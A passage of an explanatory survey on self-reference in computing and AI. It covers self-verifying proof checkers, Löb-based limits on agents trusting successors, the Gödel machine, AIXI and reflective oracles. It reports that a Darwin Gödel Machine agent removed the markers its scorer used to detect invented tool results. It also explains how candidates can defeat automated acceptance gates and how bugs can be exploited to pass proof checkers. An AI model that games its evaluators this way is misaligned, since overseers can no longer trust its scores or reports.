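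Ding and Zhang consider a more familiar kind of interpreter. It takes any program encoded as a number, checks the types itself, and returns either the code of the fully computed result or an error message. Because all codes have the same type, a program can receive its own code. They construct a program whose result would have to contain the result's own code. With ordinary codings, that code would be too long to fit inside the result, so F-omega cannot have an interpreter of this kind.

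A self-reducer is a program that takes a code and returns the code of its result. Greg Brown writes in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* that nobody has yet written one for a language of this sort. His own version for System T, a simpler language, is "fuelled", meaning it runs for at most a set number of steps. Zhang and colleagues use the same device to keep self-simulation finite.

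### Reflective languages

Kleene's theorem gives a program its source code but no access to its current run. The program can simulate itself from the beginning, but changing the simulation does not change the program. In the early 1980s Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-Lisp, a version of the language Lisp, to let a program inspect and change its own current run.

In 3-Lisp, an interpreter runs each program, another interpreter runs that interpreter, and so on without end. A program can include procedures that run one level up, as part of its own interpreter. These procedures receive the expression the interpreter was about to evaluate, the current values of the variables, and a representation of the rest of the computation. They can inspect all three and change how the program continues. A real computer can run 3-Lisp because a program uses only finitely many levels at any time, and all the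 higher interpreters behave in the standard way.

Smith's work led to a series of reflective languages, including Brown, Blond and Black. These languages let a program affect its own execution more directly than ordinary languages do, but they do not let it compute anything new, since a general-purpose language can already simulate the whole tower of interpreters.

### Proof checkers that verify themselves

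A proof checker is a program that tests whether a formal proof follows the rules of a logic. It usually relies on a small part called the kernel, which accepts or rejects each step. Verifying a checker may mean proving that the kernel implements its logic correctly, or proving that the logic itself is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a checker whose logic includes enough arithmetic from proving that logic consistent, but not from proving facts about its own code.

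| Checker | Logic used to verify it | What the proof covers | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa | its own, later that of HOL4 | a series of checkers, down to machine code | HOL4's logic and a model of the processor |
| HOL Light | its own plus an extra axiom | the basic rules of inference | the extra axiom |
| Candle | that of HOL4 | a complete kernel, down to machine code | a sufficiently strong set theory and a model of the processor |
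| MetaRocq | that of Rocq | a checker for a large part of Rocq's logic | that computations in the logic stop, and one unverified component |
| Lean4Lean | that of Lean | parts of the kernel, as of 2026 | the soundness of Lean's logic |

Jared Davis completed the theorem prover Milawa in 2009. It starts with a simple checker that accepts only the smallest steps. A user can replace this checker with a faster one after proving, in Milawa itself, that every formula the new checker accepts also has a proof in small steps. Davis made a series of such replacements. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Milawa never has to prove that the formulas it accepts are true. In 2014, Magnus Myreen and Davis used another theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa accepts only formulas that are true under the intended interpretation of its logic.

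In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light to prove that its own logic, without the axiom of infinity, is consistent. Because of Gödel's second theorem, he had to add an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets to prove the full logic consistent. Candle, which appeared in 2022, is a new implementation of HOL Light that its developers verified in HOL4. HOL4's logic is almost the same as HOL Light's, so they too had to assume a stronger set theory.

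MetaRocq was called MetaCoq until the proof checker Coq was renamed Rocq in 2025. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that MetaRocq's soundness proof assumes that computations in Rocq's logic always stop. The project also assumed that the "guard checker", which rejects recursive definitions that might run forever, was correct, although it had been a source of errors in Rocq itself.

Lean4Lean is a checker for the language Lean that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In 2024 this took 20 to 50 per cent longer than with the official kernel, which is written in C++. Lean4Lean's design closely follows the official kernel's, so a proof about one is also evidence about the other.

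Carneiro did not expect to prove in Lean that the checker always stops, because such proofs tend to require assumptions about as strong as the logic itself. Termination is not guaranteed even in principle, since Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found a Lean expression whose evaluation never ends. Lean4Lean therefore also uses fuel, a limit of 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for everything in mathlib.

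Writing the theory out in Lean also exposed a mistake in Carneiro's earlier proof, done on paper, that any two types of the same expression are equivalent. In 2024 he restated the claim as a conjecture. The correctness of the checker depends on some version of it. His proof that Lean's logic is consistent did not depend on it, but that proof assumed set theory with additional very large sets and did not directly cover some features of the current version, Lean 4.

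Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, reports a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. The work also uncovered one error that could have let the kernel accept a false theorem. According to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), the soundness of Lean's logic still had no machine-checked proof in January 2026.

### Relying on checkers for AI-written proofs

These gaps matter more now that some proofs are too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, with the help of the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day.

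A few months earlier, Lean had accepted a false result. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the "disproof" exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain data type definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the example to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of his report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another error from the same month, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol.

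Neither error shows that Lean's logic is inconsistent. Both were mistakes in the kernel that verifying the code could rule out. In the Collatz case, Lean4Lean had the same error as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was translated from the official code. Writing the checker in Lean did not prevent the error, because nobody had yet proved that part of the checker correct.

Independent checkers offer a different safeguard, since separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, did not have the error that Kumar used. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that he wrote a proof that also exploited an unrelated error in Nanoda, so both programs accepted it. Agreement between checkers is therefore strong evidence that a proof is correct when errors are accidental, but weaker evidence when a person or an AI system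 is searching for proofs that will pass. A fully verified kernel would withstand that search too, if the logic it implements is consistent.

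## Designs for agents that must trust their future selves

An agent that builds a successor has to rely on proofs the successor has not yet found, whereas a proof checker examines proofs that already exist. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem makes this reliance difficult for agents that act only on proof. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves building agents very similar to itself, which can then do the same.

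### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose agent A reasons in a theory T that contains PA. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, and otherwise does nothing, which we can assume is harmless. One possible action is to build a successor, B, that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. B may be faster than A or learn things that A does not know, so A cannot work out B's decisions in advance. It has to approve B in general terms:

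1. From B's program, A proves that B takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. A would like to conclude that B takes an action only if the action is safe.
3. For this it needs, for every action b, the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement about b only if it also proves that b is safe.

The difficulty is clearest for an action that A knows to be unsafe, such as opening a dam above a town. B will open the dam only if T proves that this is safe, so to rule it out, A would have to prove that T contains no such proof. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so A would then have proved that T is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem forbids. A therefore cannot rule out that B will open the dam, even though B reasons exactly as A does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. It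 also arises when an agent asks whether it can rely on what it will prove tomorrow.

Perhaps A only needs to know that B is as reliable as A. *AI reflection problem*, a forum post about Yudkowsky's 2011 talk, discusses a similar suggestion from Wei Dai, which is to require a proof that A and B prove the same statements. Such a proof is trivial if both use T, and Milawa replaces its checkers on similar grounds. A commenter objects that an agent can copy its theorem prover in this way but not its rule for acting. A can show only that if T is reliable, then B's actions are safe. If A is willing to act on conclusions that assume T is reliable, a successor with the same rule will be too. A must then trust everything that follows from T plus this assumption, and the same problem arises for the stronger theory.

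### Machinery that does not reason

An agent that builds ordinary machinery avoids the problem. To approve a lift controller, A can prove for each state of its circuit that the doors open only at a floor. This proof doesn't require A to infer that a statement is true because it is provable. A can even approve a theorem prover if the prover's theory is weak enough. If A reasons in PA, then for any finite set of PA's axioms, it can prove that whatever those axioms prove about the safety of an action is true. A can also use a finished proof in T from any source, because it can check the proof and repeat it.

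The obstacle therefore appears when B's theory is at least as strong as A's and A must commit before it sees B's proofs. A would have the same trouble with a stranger's program that used T as with its own future self. An agent that reasons only in Presburger arithmetic cannot state that a successor acts only on what PA proves, because every property of numbers that the agent can express is decidable and provability in PA is not.

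### Trusting a weaker successor

The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every sentence P, and build T₂, T₃ and so on in the same way. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, but an agent that uses T₀ cannot approve another that uses T₀. Alexander's families of theories, in which each theory includes the claim that those below it are true, have the same structure. Each generation can prove less than the one before, which conflicts with the aim of self-improvement. Starting with a higher theory allows more generations, but the sequence still ends at T₀.

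Herreshoff devised a way to make the descent endless. Each theory Tₙ in an infinite list has the axiom "if no number up to n codes a contradiction in set theory, then every Π₁ sentence that Tₙ₊₁ proves is true". The numbering now runs the other way, so each theory endorses the next. If set theory is consistent, each Tₙ can prove the condition by checking the numbers up to n, and so endorses its successor. "No disaster ever happens" is a Π₁ sentence if a machine can check whether a disaster happens at any given step.

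These theories are consistent if set theory is. In that case, set theory has a model containing a non-standard number that "codes a contradiction in set theory". The endorsements stop at this number, so the model contains a last theory that endorses nothing, and all the earlier ones are sound. The theories are therefore consistent in the model. They must also be consistent in reality, because a real contradiction would have an ordinary number as its code and would appear in the model too. The construction works, but the condition that stops the endorsements concerns set theory and has nothing to do with whether a successor is safe, so it hardly explains why an agent should trust one.

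### One theory for every generation

Parametric polymorphism, an idea of Benja Fallenstein's, lets every generation use the same theory. One way to set it up is to add to PA a symbol K, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and the following axiom for each formula φ:

*If K > 0 and this theory proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1).*

These axioms are true whatever number K stands for. If K is 0, they require nothing. If they are true when K is 5, then everything the theory proves about K holds for 5, which is what the axioms require when K is 6.

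Agent A now acts only if it proves that nothing bad will happen in the next K steps. Suppose it considers using one step to build a successor, B, with the same theory and the same rule. If K is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, A checks directly that the building step is safe. B will act only if the theory proves that nothing bad will happen in the following K steps, and the axiom lets A conclude that nothing bad will happen in K − 1 of them. Together with the building step, these make up the K steps A must prove safe, so A can approve B. B can approve its own successor by the same argument, and since K may be any number, the guarantee extends to any number of steps. Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument, because the theory never proves that K is greater than 0 and so never proves its own consistency.

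Each act of trust lowers K by one. An agent can therefore trust its successor to avoid an outcome at every step, but in general it cannot trust the successor to bring an outcome about eventually. A also cannot adopt B's theorems as its own, because it can use them only with K reduced by one.

Some limit of this kind is desirable. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually and can trust its successors without restriction. It could leave the button to its successor, because the successor acts only on a proof that someone will press the button. Every later agent could reason the same way, and no one would ever press it. Yudkowsky calls this the procrastination paradox.

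### Reflection in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, put part of this programme into software. They worked in HOL4, the theorem prover that Myreen and Davis used to verify Milawa. Inside its higher-order logic (the "outer" logic) they described a coded copy of the same logic (the "inner" one). They wanted to pass from "the inner logic proves P" to P itself, and their method has four parts:

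1. Assume that the outer logic has a type large enough to serve as a universe of sets.
2. Build a model of the inner logic in this universe.
3. Use an earlier theorem of Kumar and others that whatever the inner logic proves is true in every such model.
4. Prove that the coded version of P means the same in the model as P means outside it.

Most of the work went into the last part. The software proves, for example, that the meaning in the model of the code for "the successor of x" is the model's copy of the successor of x. It proves such theorems for the smallest parts of a formula first and then combines them. It can also handle user-defined types and constants. It cannot cover statements about the universe of sets itself, because the universe does not fit inside itself.

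The method requires the assumption in step 1, which Fallenstein and Kumar designed to match the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that standard set theory, if consistent, cannot prove to exist. The inner logic lacks this assumption, so a successor that reasoned in it could not approve a further successor in the same way. The method therefore allows only one step down a sequence of weaker theories. To allow more steps, they also implemented "model polymorphism", which lets a verifier use such reasoning repeatedly but assumes an infinite hierarchy of these cardinals.

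The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, reported in *New paper* (2015) that the implementation met difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. The most important arose because a single constant in higher-order logic can apply to many types. The next goal was to build toy agents that would use the principle, so the 2015 software implements a form of trust but no agent that relies on it.

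### The Gödel machine

Ten years before the paper on tiling agents, Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed an agent that rewrites itself on the strength of proofs. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts with a program that has two parts. One is a problem solver, possibly a poor one, that interacts with the environment. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe:

- how the hardware changes from one step to the next;
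- what rewards and costs the machine can incur, including the cost of computing time;
- whatever its designers know about the environment;
- the initial program itself, including the proof searcher.

The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that running it now would bring higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

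Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, because the machine must first prove that rewriting now is better than leaving the program alone and possibly finding a better rewrite later. The theorem assumes that the utility function and axioms can be formalized and that the axioms are consistent. However, consistent axioms about the hardware or environment can still be false, which could lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite.

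The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful within its limits of time and memory, and that for some environments and utility functions it can never find a suitable proof. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* expects it to succeed in simple cases. If pressing a lever brings the greatest possible reward, the machine can easily prove that it should turn itself into a program that always presses the lever. But where no computable strategy is best, or where the axioms cannot prove that one is, the commenter sees no reason for the proof search to end.

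Another comment in the same discussion notes that the machine avoids some of the trouble with Löb's theorem because it only compares two options. Keeping the old program also means relying on future proofs, so doubts about the proof system affect both options. The commenter does not regard this as a solution, because the machine might accept a design as a rewrite of itself but refuse to hand over control to the same design by any other route.

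### Testing instead of proving

Designers of self-improving systems have mostly given up on proof. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, describe the Gödel machine as the theoretical ceiling of the field. The current systems they survey update either a large AI model or the "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. Both kinds of update are based on experience, such as success at a task or criticism from another model.

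The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits its own code but replaces proof with tests, because its developers thought that proving a benefit was impossible in practice for most changes. It starts from an archive of coding agents, has one of them modify its own code, and tests the modified agent on programming tasks. If the modified agent still works, it joins the archive. In one run, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents depend on a language model, and nobody has axioms from which to prove how such a model will handle a new task.

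Yudkowsky's post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the 2013 paper, explains why he thought testing was unsuitable for some changes. If each change to an agent's goals carries an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of getting through 100 changes is about 37 per cent. Risk does not accumulate this way with proofs, because they all depend on the same axioms and hold if those axioms are true. He expected proof to be useful mainly for early changes to code, since a computer chip is far more predictable than the outside world.

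A commenter replied that a self-improving AI could take many forms, including a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions. The commenter doubted that research on proof-based agents was more likely to matter than research on one of the alternatives. Yudkowsky admitted that his model was very far from a realistic AI. He compared it to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which does not produce a working chess computer but shows that you understand the problem. The commenter's doubt has held up well as a forecast so far, since the systems that Ren and colleagues survey do not prove that their changes are safe. But the argument about accumulating risk still applies directly to those systems.

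### What an automated judge can guarantee

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what an automatic procedure can guarantee when it accepts or rejects new versions of a program. They call the procedure a gate and require it always to reach a decision. In their main example, a program's true score is 1 if it stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. No gate accepts exactly the changes that raise this score. They acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem. The proof is also similar, using a candidate program that runs the gate on itself and then behaves so that the gate's verdict is wrong.

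Their next result goes further because it applies even to a procedure that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one, and that may read the program that generates the list. Suppose the current program scores 0 and the list contains one new candidate followed by copies of the current program. The candidate runs the procedure on this list, fails if the procedure chooses it, and succeeds otherwise. The procedure therefore either chooses a program that fails or misses the only improvement.

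Letting a gate flip coins does not help. If its chance of error on any candidate is at most one in three, a program without coin flips can work through all the possible flips and adopt the more likely verdict. A gate that requires a proof of improvement from a sound theory, as the Gödel machine does, never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. This is because proving that a candidate is better includes proving that the current program never succeeds, and no algorithm can list all the programs that never succeed.

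The guarantees return if the gate has a time limit for each test and a fixed number of candidates to try. The gate then takes longer than the limit to test them all, so a candidate that runs the gate inside itself cannot finish in time. But the guarantees now apply only to the score within the limit. Moser and colleagues describe a sequence of changes that raises this score while the true score falls. With ten tasks, it works like this:

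| Version | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved too slowly to count | Tasks failed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 changes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each change speeds up one task and abandons another, and the gate approves every change. No program in the sequence refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. This kind of decline is therefore a separate problem from self-reference, and solving one does not solve the other.

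The impossibility results require only that candidates can run or imitate the judge. Like Rice's theorem, they hold whether or not the judge can describe its own proofs.

### A fixed outer program

If self-reference causes the trouble, an agent might do without it. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* proposes a design with two programs. The inner program acts in the world, though at first it does nothing. The outer program has a utility function and assumptions about the world, and it searches for proofs that a different inner program would do better. When it finds such a proof, it replaces the inner program, but it never changes itself. The commenter argues that this loses little, because the outer program could use the time a Gödel machine would spend finding its first rewrite to find an inner program that modifies itself.

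Another commenter answers that the outer program would still have to consider what the inner one might do to it. The proposer partly concedes this, because the design treats programs as if they were outside the universe, but the inner program could accidentally destroy the hardware both run on.

The Löbian obstacle can also return through the inner program. If the replacement is a lift controller or a chess player, the outer program can analyze it like any ordinary program. If it is an agent that acts on proofs in the outer program's theory, the outer program needs the same general statement that A needed about B. A fixed outer program therefore avoids the obstacle only if the inner programs are of a limited kind or if it uses tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests. Its agents rewrite their own code, but the procedure that selects and tests them stays the same.

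A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests another advantage of keeping part of a system fixed. An AI that could not change its procedures for thinking and deciding could not wreck them by mistake, although this might also limit its intelligence. The commenter also sees a problem with fixing the goal, because a goal makes sense only in terms of certain beliefs, and those beliefs have to be able to change.

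### Trust as a rule of action

The forum essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that formal proof alone is a poor model of how an agent trusts anything. An agent's formulas have to correspond to things in its environment, and no proof within its logic can guarantee that they do. A chess player who doesn't know about castling may reason correctly from the rules they know and still reach false conclusions about a game. Every agent that acts on its reasoning already assumes that its logic fits the world. The essay claims that an agent can extend this assumption to another agent's proofs in the same logic, which removes the obstacle.

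In an exchange below the essay, a critic asks what the agent would do differently. If the assumption becomes an axiom, the agent has a stronger logic that endorses the old one, so it can trust agents that use the old logic but not agents that share its new assumption. If the assumption does not enter the agent's reasoning, the agent behaves just as it did in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. The author accepts Löb's theorem and replies that agents only need to trust one another's proofs in the old logic. The critic thinks this restates the obstacle, because an agent still cannot explicitly endorse all the reasoning it acts on.

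The critic is right that the essay does not specify a new agent, but the essay's idea can be turned into one. Suppose an agent may act if it has proved the action safe, or if the action is to build another agent with this same rule. Kleene's theorem ensures that such a program exists, and each generation can build the next. But no proof shows that the result is safe. The agents might build successors forever and never do anything else, as in the procrastination paradox. The designers would have to justify the exception for building successors themselves, as they would the self-consistency axiom in one of Willard's theories.

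### Which decisions to hand over

Designers can avoid the need for general trust by making the successor submit each proof before it acts. The predecessor then only has to check the proof, which Löb's theorem does not prevent. However, the predecessor must keep checking proofs indefinitely, and the successor can never act on anything that the predecessor's theory does not prove. The choice of theory becomes critical when designers want a successor to act unsupervised or adopt stronger axioms.

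For a system that relies on tests, whether a candidate can predict the gate matters more than whether the gate can reason about itself. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that was supposed to stop inventing the results of its tools instead removed the markers that the scoring procedure used to detect this. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to construct a candidate that defeats the gate, but Moser and colleagues point out that the gate's decisions gradually reveal how it works. For the gradual decline in their example, they recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the slow tasks that the program has stopped solving. It is not known how fast the decline could be if the program adapted to the schedule of these checks.

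## Designs for agents that belong to the world they predict

Predicting the future is harder for an agent that is part of it, because its predictions affect its actions, and its actions affect whether the predictions come true. Theorists often study this problem using idealised agents with unlimited computing power, to find out which difficulties faster hardware would not remove.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of a general-purpose agent. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that give the probability of each percept after any history of actions and percepts. It works as follows:

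1. It gives each hypothesis a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A 10-bit hypothesis starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one.
2. After each percept, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the percept. A hypothesis that gave it 0.9 gains a factor of three on one that gave it 0.3.
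3. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that it will go on choosing the best actions later.

AIXI's predictions about what will happen as it acts converge on the correct probabilities, even in an environment that keeps changing, if the true environment is among its hypotheses. Game theorists call this condition a "grain of truth". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why the condition fails when the environment contains another AIXI agent.

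A program can approximate the probabilities in any of AIXI's hypotheses from below, with estimates that only rise. AIXI's choices are harder to compute because they depend on which action is best. If the current estimates for two actions are 0.61 and 0.60, later estimates may reverse the order, and no stage of the calculation rules this out. A hypothesis can therefore contain a definition of AIXI, and even prove theorems about it, but cannot predict AIXI's behaviour by reproducing it.

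Ordinary programs that make predictions have a similar problem. Suppose a program gives a probability for each next bit of a sequence. Another program can run this predictor and always output the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then never gives the actual next bit a probability above ½, however long it learns. So no program can learn to predict every sequence that programs can produce.

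When two AIXI agents meet, neither has a correct hypothesis about the other, so their predictions may never converge. Adding the missing hypothesis does not solve this, because adding agent B's strategy to agent A's hypotheses changes A's beliefs and may change its best strategy. We then have to add A's new strategy to B's hypotheses, which may change B's strategy, and so on.

AIXI also treats itself as something outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the simulation. AIXI plans assuming that it will always choose the best action, so it cannot allow for events in the world that change how it chooses, such as damage to its hardware.

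### Predicting actions as well as percepts

One remedy is to let the hypotheses predict the agent's actions too. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent "joint AIXI". Each hypothesis is a program that generates the whole history of alternating actions and percepts. The agent's own actions count as evidence, so a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts them correctly. According to Wyeth and Hutter, researchers usually assumed without proof that this design fails.

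The test case is an environment in which every action is 0 or 1 and the percept repeats the action. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. But for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the rule, because its probability for the correct percept repeatedly drops below some fixed level under 1.

Joint AIXI also assigns some probability to the history ending, because a program may stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that if we ignore this possibility and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the predictions become correct in the long run for every deterministic environment among the hypotheses. In the copying environment, joint AIXI must therefore keep assigning the missing probability to the history ending, not to the wrong percept.

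This result is limited evidence against joint AIXI, because in the proof an adversary picks actions that no program could generate. Joint AIXI's own choices are not computable either, so it might pick such actions, but nobody has shown that it would. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would behave well in ordinary environments, or whether rescaling also works for environments that involve chance.

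### A machine that does the opposite

A simpler example shows why prediction from inside the world can fail and how to repair it. Suppose machines can query an oracle that answers questions about what machines will do. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can build a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½. The machine outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so either answer is wrong.

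No definite answer is correct. If the oracle always returns yes, the machine always outputs 0, so the probability of a 1 is zero. If the oracle always returns no, the machine always outputs 1, so that probability is one.

Now suppose the oracle says yes with probability q, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q is above ½, the correct answer is yes, so q should be 1, but then 1 − q is 0. If 1 − q is below ½, the correct answer is no, so q should be 0, but then 1 − q is 1. That leaves only q = ½, where the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin and the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. This probability is neither above nor below ½, so neither answer is wrong.

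Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (*Reflective Oracles*, 2015) point out that the same conflict arises between agents that are only trying to win a game. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code. If each could predict the other, the one about to lose would switch, so no pair of choices is stable. If each tries to simulate the other, both run forever.

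More powerful machines do not help. A machine with an oracle that decides which ordinary programs stop can predict an ordinary program, but it can't in general predict another machine with the same oracle.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues extend the coin-tossing solution to all machines at once. A reflective oracle takes a machine M and a probability p. For any M that is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, it obeys these rules:

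- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle says yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle says no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

M may consult the oracle, so the rules are circular, and it is not obvious that anything satisfies them. The proof considers tables that list how often the oracle answers yes to each question. Each table determines how often every machine outputs 1, and those frequencies determine which tables the rules allow. A reflective oracle is a table that the rules allow given that same table. For the machine that does the opposite, if q is below ½, the rules allow only tables where q is 1. If q is above ½, they allow only tables where q is 0, and if q is ½, they allow any value, including ½. Because the oracle may randomise at the boundary, a general fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable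 table exists for all machines together.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Suppose action 0 would bring it $20, which it values at 1, and action 1 would bring it $15, which it values at 0.75. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) ÷ 2, which is 0.375 here, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0. The same method works if the values depend on other agents that are consulting the same oracle.

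In a game, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each must play heads half the time. If the player who wants to match chose heads more than half the time, the oracle's answers would lead the other to always choose tails. The first player would then have to choose tails too, contradicting the assumption. Every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. The theory gives players no special status, because each is an ordinary part of the other's environment.

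Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used reflective oracles to build a version of AIXI that belongs to its own class of hypotheses. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that converge on such an oracle's probabilities, although it may never be possible to tell how close they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds on this result to describe limit-computable strategies that approach a Nash equilibrium even if the players do not know which game they are playing.

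Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because it is easier to approximate than AIXI. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the approach implies about agents that improve themselves.

### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues combine this idea with the approach of joint AIXI. They call each hypothesis a "universe" because it generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Their predictor is a weighted average over universes. The programs that generate the universes can consult an oracle about the predictor's own probabilities, so a universe can contain agents that rely on the same predictor. Each query tests whether the predictor gives a particular next bit a probability greater than p after a given history. Ten queries can locate the probability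 to within about a thousandth, because each can halve the range of possible values.

This definition is also circular, since the predictor averages over universes that depend on the oracle, and the oracle reports the predictor's probabilities. The existence theorem guarantees a consistent solution for any starting weights that are positive for every program and that a program can approximate from below. The resulting predictor is called a "reflective universal inductor". The same weights may allow more than one such inductor, and the theorem does not provide a program that computes any of them. The inductor's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 in every universe of this class.

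The construction limits how many times a universe can call the oracle before each bit. This excludes agents that plan infinitely far ahead but allows agents that plan further and calculate more precisely over time. Reflective oracles have no such limit. But if a machine might run forever without producing an output, a reflective oracle may arbitrarily assign the missing probability to the output 0 or 1, while the reflective universal inductor leaves it out.

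These agents treat their own choices as evidence about other agents. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same agent, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If they choose differently, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent that thinks its choice is unrelated to the other's should defect, because defecting gets it more points whatever the other does. But an agent that thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability 0.9 expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting.

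Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses leads to such beliefs. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the program that describes it can reuse code. They prove that weights based on program length always create some connection between an agent and its environment, and that this connection is arbitrarily strong for some agent-environment pairs. The proof does not show that any two real agents would find each other similar enough to cooperate.

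In the long run, such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium". Each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs nearly match what it observes. Its beliefs about actions it never takes can still be badly wrong. For example, an agent may regard any departure from its routine as a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, so it never departs and never discovers the mistake. For any deterministic strategy and environment, some starting beliefs would make that strategy look best. New forms of cooperation are therefore possible under the theory but not guaranteed.

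### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that, unlike the reflective universal inductor, is a program. It assigns probabilities to the sentences of a theory such as PA and revises them each day, while a slow process of deduction supplies new theorems. Because PA can describe any program, some of these sentences are about the reasoner's own probabilities, including those it will assign in future.

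The design treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means that anyone can buy or sell shares from the reasoner at 70 cents. The traders are programs that decide reasonably quickly what to buy and sell. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm sets its prices as follows:

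1. It gives each trader a budget and combines them all into a single trader, in which those later on the list have less influence.
2. It works out how the combined trader would respond to any set of prices. Traders must respond continuously, so a tiny change in price cannot cause a sudden jump in what they buy.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined trader would buy only at close to $1 and sell only at close to nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that they exist. On day n the trader can then gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which adds up to no more than $1 over all the days.

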